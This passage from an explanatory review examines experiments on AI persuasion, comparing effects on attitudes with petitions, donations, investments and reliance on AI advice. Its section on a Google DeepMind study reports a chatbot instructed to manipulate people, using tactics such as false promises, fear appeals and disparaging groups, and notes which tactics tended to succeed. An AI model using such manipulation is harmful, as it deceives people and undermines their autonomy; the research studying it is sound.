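The researchers conclude that information drives AI's effect on attitudes but not its effect on behavior. The claim about attitudes has good support. Participants reported their learning and their attitudes in the same questionnaire, so a pleasant conversation might raise both, but the *Science* study found the same relationship when it measured information by counting the claims in the AI's messages.

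The strategy that relied on facts produced 16 additional signatures for every hundred people, about four-fifths of the average for the other seven strategies. The second half of the claim is therefore too strong if it means that information doesn't get people to sign. The results support the narrower claim that relying on facts is no better than the other strategies at getting signatures, and may be somewhat worse.

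### How much can 15 conditions show?

Although thousands of people took part, each correlation rests on only 15 or 8 points, one for each condition. More participants make each point more accurate, but they don't add points. To see how uncertain the correlations are, we can convert r to a quantity whose chance error is easier to calculate:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3)

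Here n is the number of conditions. For the first study, z is 0.05 and its standard error is 1 ÷ √12 ≈ 0.29, so the 95 percent interval for z runs from −0.52 to 0.62. Converting z back to a correlation gives an interval from about −0.47 to 0.55. The same calculation for the second study gives a correlation between −0.60 and 0.79. Attitudes could therefore be a fairly good, useless, or even misleading guide to which strategies win signatures.

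Combining the two studies narrows the interval to about −0.37 to 0.51, but this treats differences between AI models and differences between persuasion strategies as the same kind of evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered the correlation test only for the second study, which has the wider interval. The analysis in the first study was exploratory.

Noise in the signing effects could also hide a real relationship, and the attenuation formula gives a rough estimate of how much it would weaken the correlation in the second study. The researchers' test for differences between the eight strategies gave a statistic of 22.42, compared with about 7 expected if all eight worked equally well. This implies that about 69 percent of the variation in the signing effects was real, since (22.42 − 7) ÷ 22.42 ≈ 0.69. If the attitude effects had a reliability of 0.9, a true correlation of 0.9 would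 appear as about 0.71.

That is much higher than the observed 0.18, so noise probably isn't the whole explanation. But 0.71 lies inside the interval, so eight strategies are too few to rule out noise alone.

The first study is more vulnerable to noise because it had only about 430 people per condition. Chance would typically shift each condition's signing rate by about 2 percentage points. If the true effects varied about as much as in the second study, a true correlation of 0.9 would appear as about 0.55, at the top of the interval. If the effects varied half as much, the same correlation would appear as less than 0.4, which the data can't exclude.

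The low correlations are more informative than this suggests because the same people provided the opinions and the signatures. If one condition happened to receive unusually agreeable participants, it would tend to score high on both measures. That would push the correlations up, yet they stayed near zero.

Another reason for caution is that the effects on signing varied little between strategies, which makes it hard to find out what predicts them. Across the eight strategies, the effect on signing ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 points, while the effect on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. If all eight strategies were equally good, the highest and lowest signing effects would still typically differ by 3 or 4 points by chance, so the true range is probably smaller than the observed 7.5 points.

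A likely reason for the narrow spread is that the conversations had so much in common. Every AI was told to get the participant to sign, and each held the participant's attention for several minutes. If the request and the attention accounted for most of the effect on signing, the choice of arguments could change it only a little. This would also explain why strategies with very different effects on opinion had similar effects on signing.

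The AIs in the petition experiments were all instructed to collect signatures, so any change in opinion was partly a side effect. This limits how far the result extends to other studies, such as the *Science* study, where the AIs were meant to change opinions. If all the AIs were instructed to change opinions, the more persuasive ones might also collect more signatures.

Treatments can also rank the same on attitudes and actions when they differ more from each other. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI did better than professional canvassers both at changing political attitudes and at raising real donations.

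Two other results from the petition experiments are better supported than the correlations. The first is that some of the eight strategies did not significantly change support for the petition, yet all eight raised signing by at least 16 points. Measuring only attitudes would have made those strategies look ineffective. This result doesn't depend on how the strategies rank, so the small number of conditions matters much less.

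Second, the effect on signing was larger than the effect on attitudes even in standard deviations. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 0.5, so an increase of 19.7 percentage points is at least 0.197 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 0.39 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 standard deviations for support for the petition. The attitude measure therefore understated the AI's influence on signing, an easy act that the AI was specifically trying to bring about. In the health behavior experiments described earlier, by contrast, intentions changed more than behavior.

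### Persuading opponents and mobilizing supporters

Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which changes what people favor, from mobilization, which gets people to act on what they already favor. Mobilization can work without any argument about political issues. In a 2008 study, Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer raised turnout in a Michigan primary by about 8 percentage points by mailing people a threat to tell their neighbors whether they had voted.

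The petition experiments fit this distinction. AI affected attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, and behavior mainly among those who had. The first study counted participants as supporters if they rated their agreement above 5 on the seven-point scale.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether this pattern arose partly because supporters start near the top of the attitude scale, and concluded that this didn't explain the difference. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs a test in new data.

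An invented example shows how the two processes can affect opinions and signatures differently. At the start, 500 of the 1,000 people in each group support a petition. One chatbot offers facts, and another helps people plan when and how to sign.

| | Neutral chatbot | Chatbot that offers facts | Chatbot that helps people plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average support among initial non-supporters (1–7) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
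| Average support among initial supporters (1–7) | 6.2 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Average support overall | 4.6 | 5.15 | 4.7 |
| Initial non-supporters who sign | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| Initial supporters who sign | 150 | 225 | 290 |
| Total signatures | 175 | 275 | 320 |

The facts change many more opinions, but mostly among people who are still unlikely to sign. The planning chatbot barely changes opinions but wins more signatures, because it reaches people who already agreed and had not yet acted. As in O'Keefe's example of two messages, attitudes predict who signs but not which chatbot wins more signatures.

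The American election experiment found a similar division using self-reports alone. The AI changed candidate preference mostly among people who opposed its candidate, and raised the stated likelihood of voting among that candidate's supporters. It didn't significantly change how likely opponents said they were to vote. The effect on turnout intentions was small partly because the typical participant had already answered 100 out of 100. Among those who had answered less than 100, the effect was 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 for Harris supporters.

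This evidence is weaker than the petition evidence, partly because nobody checked who voted. Lin and colleagues also instructed the AI to treat supporters and opponents differently, so the contrast may come from what the AI said as well as from whom it was talking to. The pattern was also inconsistent elsewhere. In Canada, neither candidate's supporters became significantly more likely to say they would vote, and in Poland only one candidate's supporters did.

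Facts also had uneven effects in these experiments. In Canada, telling the pro-Poilievre AI to avoid facts cut the increase in people who said they would vote for Poilievre from 7.2 points to 2.5. The same instruction made no significant difference to the pro-Carney AI's effect on vote choice, or to either candidate's supporters' likelihood of voting. This is compatible with facts mattering more for choosing a side than for acting, but it is far from a clear test.

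The distinction affects which risks deserve attention. An AI that tricks people into supporting a policy wrongs them even if they never act, whereas one that reminds supporters to sign a petition helps them do something they already favor, which is much less troubling for them as individuals. Such reminders could still change political outcomes if one side has far more access to these systems than the other, and opinion surveys would show almost none of the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues regard people who agree but have not yet acted as arguably the group of greatest concern.

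Whether attitude change leads to action also affects what a campaign would want from an AI. The *Science* study raised the worry that making models more persuasive makes them less truthful, because it leads them to pack conversations with claims. This danger is greatest when a campaign wants to change minds. A campaign that only wanted signatures from its own supporters would gain little from a more persuasive model, and might do better with a chatbot that helped them plan.

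### Why did earlier research find a closer match?

O'Keefe's comparison of 317 studies found that messages had very similar relative effects on attitudes, intentions and behavior, which seems to contradict the petition experiments. The findings may disagree less than they seem to, because the 317 studies provide far more data than 23 conditions, and the intervals around the two petition correlations include moderately strong relationships.

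The experiments also differed in what they tested. Most conventional message studies compare ways of presenting an argument, and a better argument might well increase both support and action. The second petition study used strategies such as planning and growing commitments, which are designed to help people act on views they already hold. These can increase signing without first changing attitudes, and a conversation gives an AI more opportunity to use them than a poster or leaflet would.

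Another possible reason is the choice of attitude question. The petition experiments measured support for the petition and for the organization behind it, not attitudes toward signing. By the matching principle, a question about signing with one's own name and email address should predict signatures better. The petition correlations also left out intentions, which did especially well in O'Keefe's comparison. They therefore don't show that every self-report would rank the strategies badly.

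These explanations lead to different predictions. If the problem is noise, a larger study should find a clear positive correlation. If the problem is the attitude question, stated intentions to sign should correlate with signatures even where support doesn't. If planning and commitment change action without changing attitudes, the correlation should be stronger among strategies that use only arguments.

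A study would need about 29 conditions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an observed correlation of 0.5. With 1,000 people in each condition, it would be roughly three times the size of the second petition study.

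## What happens when AI persuasion is measured in money and commitments?

The petition experiments mainly measured an act that cost participants nothing. Other experiments have measured what people do with small sums of money. Most of these also recorded attitudes or trust, so we can compare self-reports with behavior. The money was real in some studies and imaginary in others, which limits what each study can show.

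### AI against professional fundraisers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI systems competed with human persuaders in typed conversations with paid online participants. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The third of the four experiments measured attitudes, and the fourth measured donations.

The human persuaders in both were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the attitude contest, 19 canvassers argued for ten positions on UK policy that they had received a week earlier. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations in their career. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

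In the donation contest, 18 canvassers competed against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had collected more than £820,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude had instructions to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. After about ten minutes of conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The 2,888 participants included a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

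| | Attitudes (points out of 100) | Donations (pence out of £1) |
|---|---|---|
| Canvassers compared with control | +6.9 (95% interval 5.4 to 8.5) | +6.6 (1.5 to 11.6) |
| AI compared with control | about +12.8 | +21.3 (16.6 to 26.0) |
| AI compared with canvassers | +5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) | +14.7 (11.3 to 18.1) |

The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the AI's donors gave about 13 pence more. The comparison also fills a gap left by the petition experiments, which had no group that was simply asked to sign. Because the canvassers also asked for money in a conversation about the same charity, asking alone can't explain the AI's lead.

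The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations. The AI's effect was 21.3 pence and the canvassers' was 6.6 pence, a ratio of about 3.2. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more reliable.

The two contests also differ in too many ways to show whether AI has a bigger advantage with money than with opinions. The attitude contest used three AI models instructed to provide information, while the donation contest used only the model that had performed best so far, with different instructions and a different subject.

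The researchers make a good case that the AI changed attitudes more than people did because it wrote longer messages, faster. In the first experiment, the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while champion debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed in the second experiment, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across 13 groups of persuaders in the two experiments, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent.

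Nobody has tested whether the same explanation holds for donations, because the donation contest had no slowed-down AI. The ratings participants gave their partner don't settle the question. Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasion strategies in the questionnaire. The largest difference, 15 points out of 100, was for helping people plan how they would act. The difference was only about 10 points for explaining what a donation achieves, the one strategy the AI was told to use. The researchers acknowledge that these answers may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

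### What was left months later

When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments repeated their attitude ratings. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of the human persuaders, who included debaters and ordinary people as well as canvassers, had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The AI's lead over the humans had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5 but was still detectable.

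About four and a half months later, people from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. Those who had talked to the AI gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser (interval −2.2 to 5.0), down from 14.7 pence more in the first decision.

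The donation data are too imprecise to show that effects on behavior fade faster than effects on attitudes. The AI's lead in attitudes shrank to about 27 percent of its original size. If its lead in donations had shrunk by the same proportion, it would have been about 4 pence, which is inside the interval.

Persistence also matters differently for the two outcomes. An attitude that fades after a month may never affect a vote, but a charity keeps a donation even if the donor loses enthusiasm the same day. Persuasion has to last only a few minutes to produce a single gift or a fraudulent payment. Follow-up measurements matter more for regular giving, which people have to keep choosing.

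### The Google DeepMind manipulation study

Akbulut and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate people in three areas: public policy, finance and health. Their nine experiments had 10,101 participants in the UK, the United States and India. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group talked to an AI that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, but was told not to deceive. The second talked to an AI that had the same kind of goal and was explicitly told to use manipulative tactics. The third read flip cards with short written arguments that favored one side.

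The flip cards were also one-sided, so the study compares AI persuasion with written persuasion. An AI may therefore have changed many people's minds even if it did no better than the cards.

Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. If they started on the opposite side from the AI or cards, the researchers counted the belief as "flipped" when the answer crossed 50. If they started neutral or on the same side as the AI or cards, the researchers counted it as "strengthened" when the answer moved at least halfway to that side's end of the scale, for instance from 60 to 80.

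Participants could next make an in-principle commitment at no cost. In the policy experiments, they could express interest in signing a petition, and in the finance and health experiments, they could ask to talk to an adviser about their choice. The monetary commitment came after that. Depending on the experiment, participants could give part of a bonus to a civic group, invest an extra bonus in the strategy they had just chosen, or give up part of a bonus for a short supply of a nutritional supplement. The civic groups, funds and supplements were invented, but participants believed their money was at stake.

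The table shows the percentage of people in each group who had each outcome, calculated from the counts in the study's appendix. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the flip-card group.

| Area and outcome | Flip cards | AI with a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened belief | 47 | 55* | 56* |
| Policy: flipped belief | 31 | 46* | 49* |
| Policy: interest in petition | 34 | 39* | 40* |
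| Policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 17 | 42* | 49* |
| Finance: flipped belief | 35 | 62* | 65* |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52 | 60* | 62* |
| Health: strengthened belief | 58 | 50* | 59 |
| Health: flipped belief | 46 | 41 | 55* |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Health: paid for supplement | 10 | 10 | 11 |

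Akbulut and colleagues also present these results as odds ratios, which can make effects sound larger than they are. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. In finance, the odds of a flipped belief were 3.44 times as high with the manipulative AI as with the flip cards. But the share of people whose belief flipped was less than twice as high, at 65 percent with the AI and 35 percent with the cards.

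In all three areas, the effects on money were much smaller than those on beliefs. Compared with the flip cards, the manipulative AI raised the rate of flipped beliefs by 30 percentage points in finance, 18 in policy and 9 in health. It raised the rate of monetary commitments by about 10, 3 and 1 points, respectively. A study that measured only beliefs would have correctly identified finance as the area where the AI had the most influence, but would have given an exaggerated idea of how many people would act.

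The policy experiments provide weak evidence that AI slightly increased donations. Neither AI group differed significantly from the flip-card group, but the two AI groups had almost identical donation rates. Combining them gives an increase of 2.6 percentage points over the flip cards, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.2 to 4.9. The evidence is weak because this calculation was made after the fact and without a correction for multiple tests.

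### What the commitments do and don't measure

Some of these commitments are hard to interpret. A person may ask for a financial adviser because they are eager to carry out a plan or because they doubt it. If the AI made some people confident enough to skip the adviser and others keen to see one, the two effects would cancel out. That could explain why requests for advice barely changed in finance even though beliefs changed a lot.

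The policy commitments have a different problem. Participants saw only a petition and a civic group that agreed with their final view, and the researchers defined success as an act in line with the AI's goal. Changing people's views could therefore increase the number of successes even if nobody became more willing to act on their views, so part of the effect on petitions may just reflect the change in belief.

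In finance, people decided whether to invest the extra bonus in their own chosen mix of funds, so the decision measures confidence in a plan more than acceptance of the AI's argument. Investing also wasn't clearly a mistake. In the American version, participants believed that an invested dollar could become $2, stay at $1 or shrink to 50 cents. If these outcomes were equally likely, an invested dollar would be worth about $1.17 on average. The finance result is good evidence that conversations with AI can affect decisions about money, but not that people made worse decisions.

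The differences between areas could also come from the tasks. The health flip cards were particularly persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group, and this left the AI less room to outperform them. Participants also found the health chatbot more repetitive and less helpful than the others, which the researchers suggest may be due to the model's safeguards on health topics. The study therefore can't show that people are generally harder to manipulate about health than about money.

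### Differences between countries

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed in only 5 of 12. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to make both kinds of commitment, so India would rank last of the three countries by change in belief but first by money.

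However, these comparisons combine the AI groups with the flip-card group, so they show how often people in each country changed their minds or committed money, not how strongly the AI affected them. Indian participants might have been more willing to donate regardless of what they read. The bonuses also differed (£3 in the UK, $3 in the United States and ₹180 in India for the policy task) and may have felt more valuable to participants in some countries than in others. To find out whether AI manipulation works better in one country than another, researchers would need to measure the effect of AI relative to the flip cards within each country, then compare those effects between countries.

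### Why more manipulative tactics didn't bring more success

In the policy conversations, Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to look for eight manipulative tactics, such as false promises and appeals to fear. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of responses from the AI instructed to manipulate and in 8.8 percent of responses from the AI given only a goal. Yet the two AIs did about equally well on all four policy outcomes.

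One likely reason is that some tactics work and others backfire. Conversations in which the AI appealed to fear or guilt tended to be less successful at changing beliefs, while those in which it disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news media tended to be more successful. A count that combines these tactics could therefore rise without any change in persuasion.

These correlations don't prove that guilt puts people off, because an AI may turn to guilt when a participant is already resisting. The resistance would then explain both the tactic and the failure. The researchers randomized the AI's overall instructions but not the tactics in each conversation, and they didn't correct these correlations for the number of tests.

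Both AIs could also make plenty of ordinary arguments, and more than two-thirds of the manipulative AI's responses contained none of the eight tactics. If people were persuaded mainly by facts or sustained attention, which both AIs could provide, adding threats and guilt might have made little difference.

Measurement error could also hide a relationship. The automated judge matched experts on clear examples with about 95 percent accuracy, but on a harder set, made up largely of borderline cases, it agreed with human raters only 57 percent of the time. People also find these cases difficult, so the measured frequency of manipulation is uncertain.

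The finding is also limited to policy, where the researchers counted the tactics. In health, the AI instructed to manipulate flipped 55 percent of opposing beliefs, clearly more than the 41 percent flipped by the AI without those instructions. But 11 percent of people gave up money for the supplement with the first AI and 10 percent with the second, a difference well within chance.

### Trusted chatbots and donations

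Two experiments at Delft University of Technology varied a charity chatbot's tone to see whether the more trusted chatbot would also raise more money. In both, people talked for three minutes with a GPT-4o-based chatbot that asked for donations to a fictional wildlife charity. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate, so the donations were hypothetical.

*Persuasion in Pixels and Prose* (Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025) tested optimistic and pessimistic chatbots on 344 participants. People trusted the optimistic chatbot more and considered it more competent and benevolent. They gave it €5.42 on average and the pessimistic one €4.82, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

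The researchers conclude that the chatbot's attitude influenced trust but did not affect donations, but the data don't rule out an effect on donations. The €0.60 difference in donations has a 95 percent interval from about −€0.17 to €1.37, so optimism may have had no effect or may have increased donations by a quarter. Donations moved in the same direction as trust, but the experiment was too small to show whether this was more than chance.

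The second experiment, reported in *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Gu and colleagues, 2026), used eight chatbots with 360 participants. Each chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. As before, people found the pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and less competent, but this time those chatbots received slightly larger donations (p = 0.05).

Individual participants who rated the chatbot one point higher on trust still gave €0.97 more, and those who rated it one point higher on competence gave another €0.92. Pessimism lowered trust by 0.22 points and perceived competence by 0.37. If these ratings determined donations, the pessimistic chatbots should have received about €0.55 less (0.22 × 0.97 + 0.37 × 0.92), but they received slightly more. Using the correlation across people to predict which chatbot raises more money therefore leads to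 the wrong answer, an error called the atomistic fallacy.

The order of the questions might explain the correlation. In both experiments, participants chose their donation before they rated the chatbot, so someone who had just given €8 might describe it as trustworthy to justify the decision. A generous person might also rate any charity's representative favorably, whatever its tone.

The 2026 experiment is too weak to show that gloomy chatbots raise more money. The effect was small and borderline significant, the eight chatbots did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.07), and the earlier experiment's result was in the opposite direction. Genç and colleagues suggest that people may donate to relieve a bad mood, but they didn't test whether mood caused the donations. They also warn of "affective dark patterns", designs that exploit users' emotions.

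Self-reported empathy matched donations more closely than trust did. Before the chat in the 2025 experiment, some participants saw a picture of polar bears in either pleasant or distressing conditions, and others saw no picture. Those who saw no picture donated more and reported more empathy for the cause than those who saw the distressing one. In the 2026 experiment, neither empathy nor donations differed significantly among the eight chatbots. These results fit the matching principle, since empathy for the wildlife is more closely related to the decision to donate than trust in a chatbot is, but the experiments had too few conditions to establish the principle.

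### Purchases and green choices

There is less evidence on purchases. Of the experiments above, the DeepMind supplement task comes closest to measuring them, since participants believed they were giving up part of their pay for a product. Neither AI significantly increased spending. But this result may not apply to an AI that helps a shopper choose between phones, because the supplement was unfamiliar and participants had never planned to buy one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites *Commercial persuasion in AI-mediated conversations*, by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), as evidence that chatbots can persuade people to make purchases.

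Research on pro-environmental behavior shows how easily a study can move away from what people do. In *From Synthetic to Human*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) set out to test whether chatbots could encourage greener behavior, using about 1,200 real Americans and two sets of language models acting as participants. The "simulated" participants had profiles based on the real people, and the "synthetic" ones had invented profiles. Each participant, real or artificial, read a text or talked to a chatbot about climate change and plastic.

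In the preprint *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, artificial participants changed their answers much more than people did. Talking to a chatbot that didn't personalize its messages raised support for climate policies by about 1.4 points out of 100 among real people, about 5 among simulated participants based on real people's profiles, and about 10 among synthetic ones. Using real profiles reduced the exaggeration, but the effect was still more than three times too large.

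The artificial participants were no better at ranking the experiment's four persuasion strategies, which included appeals to morality and asking people to imagine their future selves. Across these strategies, the post-treatment answers of artificial and real participants correlated at −0.89 for climate beliefs and −0.91 for policy support. These results give researchers no reason to rely on the simulation's ranking. They don't show that it ranks strategies backward, because with only four strategies, even correlations this strong aren't statistically significant.

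Doudkin and colleagues used 15,000 synthetic participants to choose the four strategies they tested from a longer list, but real people barely responded to those four. One of the rejected strategies might have worked better, but we can't tell from this experiment because it didn't test them on real people.

The published title refers to "actual" behavior change, but most of the measures were self-reports. Participants reported their use of single-use plastic and their intentions, and chose from a set of sustainable and ordinary products in a task within the survey. The study did not measure their waste or check their shopping receipts. It is therefore better evidence that simulated answers exaggerate real answers than that either predicts behavior. A researcher who uses simulated intentions to forecast recycling assumes both that they match real intentions and that real intentions predict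 behavior, and the second assumption could be wrong even if the simulation were perfect.

### Do attitudes and money agree?

Self-report and behavior agree fairly well on whether an effect exists when a study compares an AI with something quite different. AI changed both attitudes and donations more than professional canvassers did, and it affected both beliefs and investments in the DeepMind finance task. The evidence is less consistent when a study compares two similar chatbots, or when the behavior involves a product that people may not want. A change in attitude is therefore a reason to test whether behavior also changes, but it can't replace that test.

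AI's effects on attitudes and behavior differ in size, and neither is consistently larger. Measuring beliefs alone would have greatly overstated the AI's effect on spending in the DeepMind experiments, while measuring attitudes alone would have understated its effect on signing in the petition experiments. The AIs' different goals may explain this. DeepMind's AIs argued for a view, and participants learned afterward that they could spend money, whereas the petition AIs asked people to sign from the start. The AI that raised money for Save the Children also sought donations directly, and its effect was large. No study has yet given the same AI both goals on the same issue, so differences in topic, participants and what the action required could also explain the pattern.

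Rankings are more trustworthy when the differences are large. AI ranked ahead of canvassers on both attitudes and money, and finance ranked first among DeepMind's three areas on both measures, followed by policy and health. But policy ranked first on in-principle commitments, and trust did not predict which charity chatbot would raise more. An attitude study could help a company decide whether to replace its fundraisers with an AI, but to choose between two versions of the AI, the company would have to measure how much money each one raises.

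## Does stated trust in an AI predict reliance on it?

In the charity experiments, the more trusted chatbots did not reliably raise more money. But researchers who ask people whether they trust an AI usually want to know whether those people will act on its advice. Stated trust predicts this moderately well when we compare one person with another, but it predicts much less well whether people follow the advice when they should.

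### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

In a 2004 article, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. This is the most common definition in research on AI, according to *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025). Reliance, by contrast, is an act, such as changing an answer to match the AI's. Whether reliance is appropriate also depends on whether the AI was right, so researchers can judge this only if they know the correct answer.

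People can trust an AI and still not rely on it if they trust themselves more. A doctor might rate her trust in a diagnostic system 8 out of 10 but overrule it because she would rate her trust in herself 9. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants wrote plans and could ask an AI for advice. When they asked, 53 percent of their plans were more than 80 percent similar to the AI's, compared with 5 percent when they declined. They followed the advice more closely when they had more confidence in the AI, and less closely when they had more confidence in their own planning. A question that asks only about trust in the AI misses people's confidence in themselves.

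People can also rely on an AI they don't trust, because they are in a hurry or have nobody better to ask. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes interviews with students who relied heavily on AI even though they doubted its competence, citing invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less, partly because of social barriers to asking for help. This finding compares two sources of help, and doesn't show that the students who trusted AI most relied on it least.

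### How researchers measure reliance

In the usual experiment, people answer a question, see the AI's advice and answer again. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 papers on appropriate reliance, and 20 used this design. The initial answer is important because a final answer that matches the AI's may only mean that the person and the AI agreed from the start, as *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) explains.

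Asking for an initial answer may also change how much people rely on the AI. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) describe this step in *Show me the evidence* as a form of cognitive forcing, which reduces overreliance by making people think before they accept advice. Someone who asks a chatbot a question at home usually hasn't written down their own answer first.

The simplest measures count how often people end up with the AI's answer or move to it:

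agreement rate = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all final answers

switch rate = switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases of initial disagreement

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the person moved toward the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − initial estimate| ÷ |advice − initial estimate|

Suppose someone values a house at £200,000, the AI says £250,000 and the person settles on £220,000. The weight of advice is 20,000 ÷ 50,000 = 0.4. (Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down, which would give 2.5.)

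None of these measures depends on whether the advice was right. In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that do:

relative AI reliance = correct switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = correct answers the person kept ÷ cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

In an invented example, Daniel answers 100 yes-or-no questions. He and the AI initially agree on 40 of them and are right on 30 of those. On another 40, Daniel is wrong and the AI is right. He switches to the AI's answer on 28 of these, so his relative AI reliance is 70 percent. On the last 20, he is right and the AI is wrong. He keeps his answer on 8, so his relative self-reliance is 40 percent.

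The AI raised Daniel's score from 50 to 66, but he would have scored 70 by copying it every time. He could barely tell good advice from bad, since he switched on 70 percent of the questions where the AI was right and on 60 percent of those where it was wrong. His two ratios are therefore 70 percent (switching when the AI was right) and 40 percent (keeping his own answer when it was wrong). They add up to 110 percent, compared with about 100 percent for someone who switches at random.

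The table compares him with two other participants who saw the same questions and advice.

| | Daniel | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Switch rate | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Relative AI reliance | 28 of 40 (70%) | 40 of 40 (100%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 8 of 20 (40%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Correct final answers | 66 | 90 | 50 |

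All three switched 40 times, so they might well report the same trust. But Maria used the advice perfectly, and Tom gained nothing from it. A trust score measures a person's overall opinion of the AI, and an agreement rate measures how often they ended up with its answer. Neither shows which advice they followed.

Many studies instead report over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice), but their formulas differ. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, divide switches to the AI's wrong answer by the disagreements in which the AI was wrong. By that method, Daniel's over-reliance is 12 ÷ 20 = 60 percent, and his under-reliance is 12 ÷ 40 = 30 percent. The formulas that Raees and Papangelis list divide by all initial disagreements, which makes both figures 12 ÷ 60 = 20 percent, so Daniel no longer appears more prone to over-reliance than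 to under-reliance.

All the measures of appropriateness need a correct answer to compare with. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may not have one. If a chatbot advises someone to leave their partner, researchers can record whether the person does so, but they can't easily score the decision as right or wrong.

### How well do trust ratings predict reliance?

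Warren and colleagues measured trust and reliance in a fact-checking experiment with 208 people. Each participant saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two evidence documents they could open. For each claim, they chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Afterward, they rated their trust in the AI on a five-point scale. People who trusted it more also used its verdicts more (r = 0.425), so trust accounted for about 18 percent of the variance in reliance. This is close to the average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and behavior that Kraus found in older research on other subjects.

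As in the charity experiments, participants gave their ratings last, so relying on the AI may have increased their trust, which could explain some of the correlation. The correlation also doesn't show whether people who trusted the AI more relied on it appropriately. Participants used 73 percent of the correct verdicts and 36 percent of the incorrect ones, but Warren and colleagues correlated trust only with the overall rate. Those with more trust reported using the evidence less (r = −0.29), which could make them more likely to miss the AI's mistakes.

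One result in the article seems to contradict the main correlation, which is positive. Warren and colleagues report that trust and use of the AI's advice correlated negatively in all three groups of the experiment, which saw different explanations (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The groups did not differ significantly in trust or reliance, so combining them is very unlikely to have produced a clearly positive correlation. The three figures may instead come from the analysis of trust and use of the evidence, since they average −0.29, the same as the overall correlation in that analysis.

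*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found a weaker link between trust and reliance. It compared four versions of a chatbot that differed in warmth and in how much they tailored replies to the user's situation. In every version, 38 to 44 percent of participants went from approving an expert's view to rejecting it after talking to the AI. People who considered the AI more competent relied on it somewhat more (standardized coefficient 0.21, p = 0.04). The study found no evidence that warmth or tailoring affected reliance by changing trust.

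Srinivasan and Thomason report much higher correlations. They had 60 laypeople answer science questions and 20 doctors diagnose patients from written symptoms. Each person made 30 decisions with the help of a simulated AI. After each decision, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Across the three versions of the experiment, the correlation between trust and the switch rate on the next decision ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. Trust also correlated with over-reliance (accepting bad advice) at 0.50 to 0.78 and with under-reliance (rejecting good advice) at −0.74 to −0.90.

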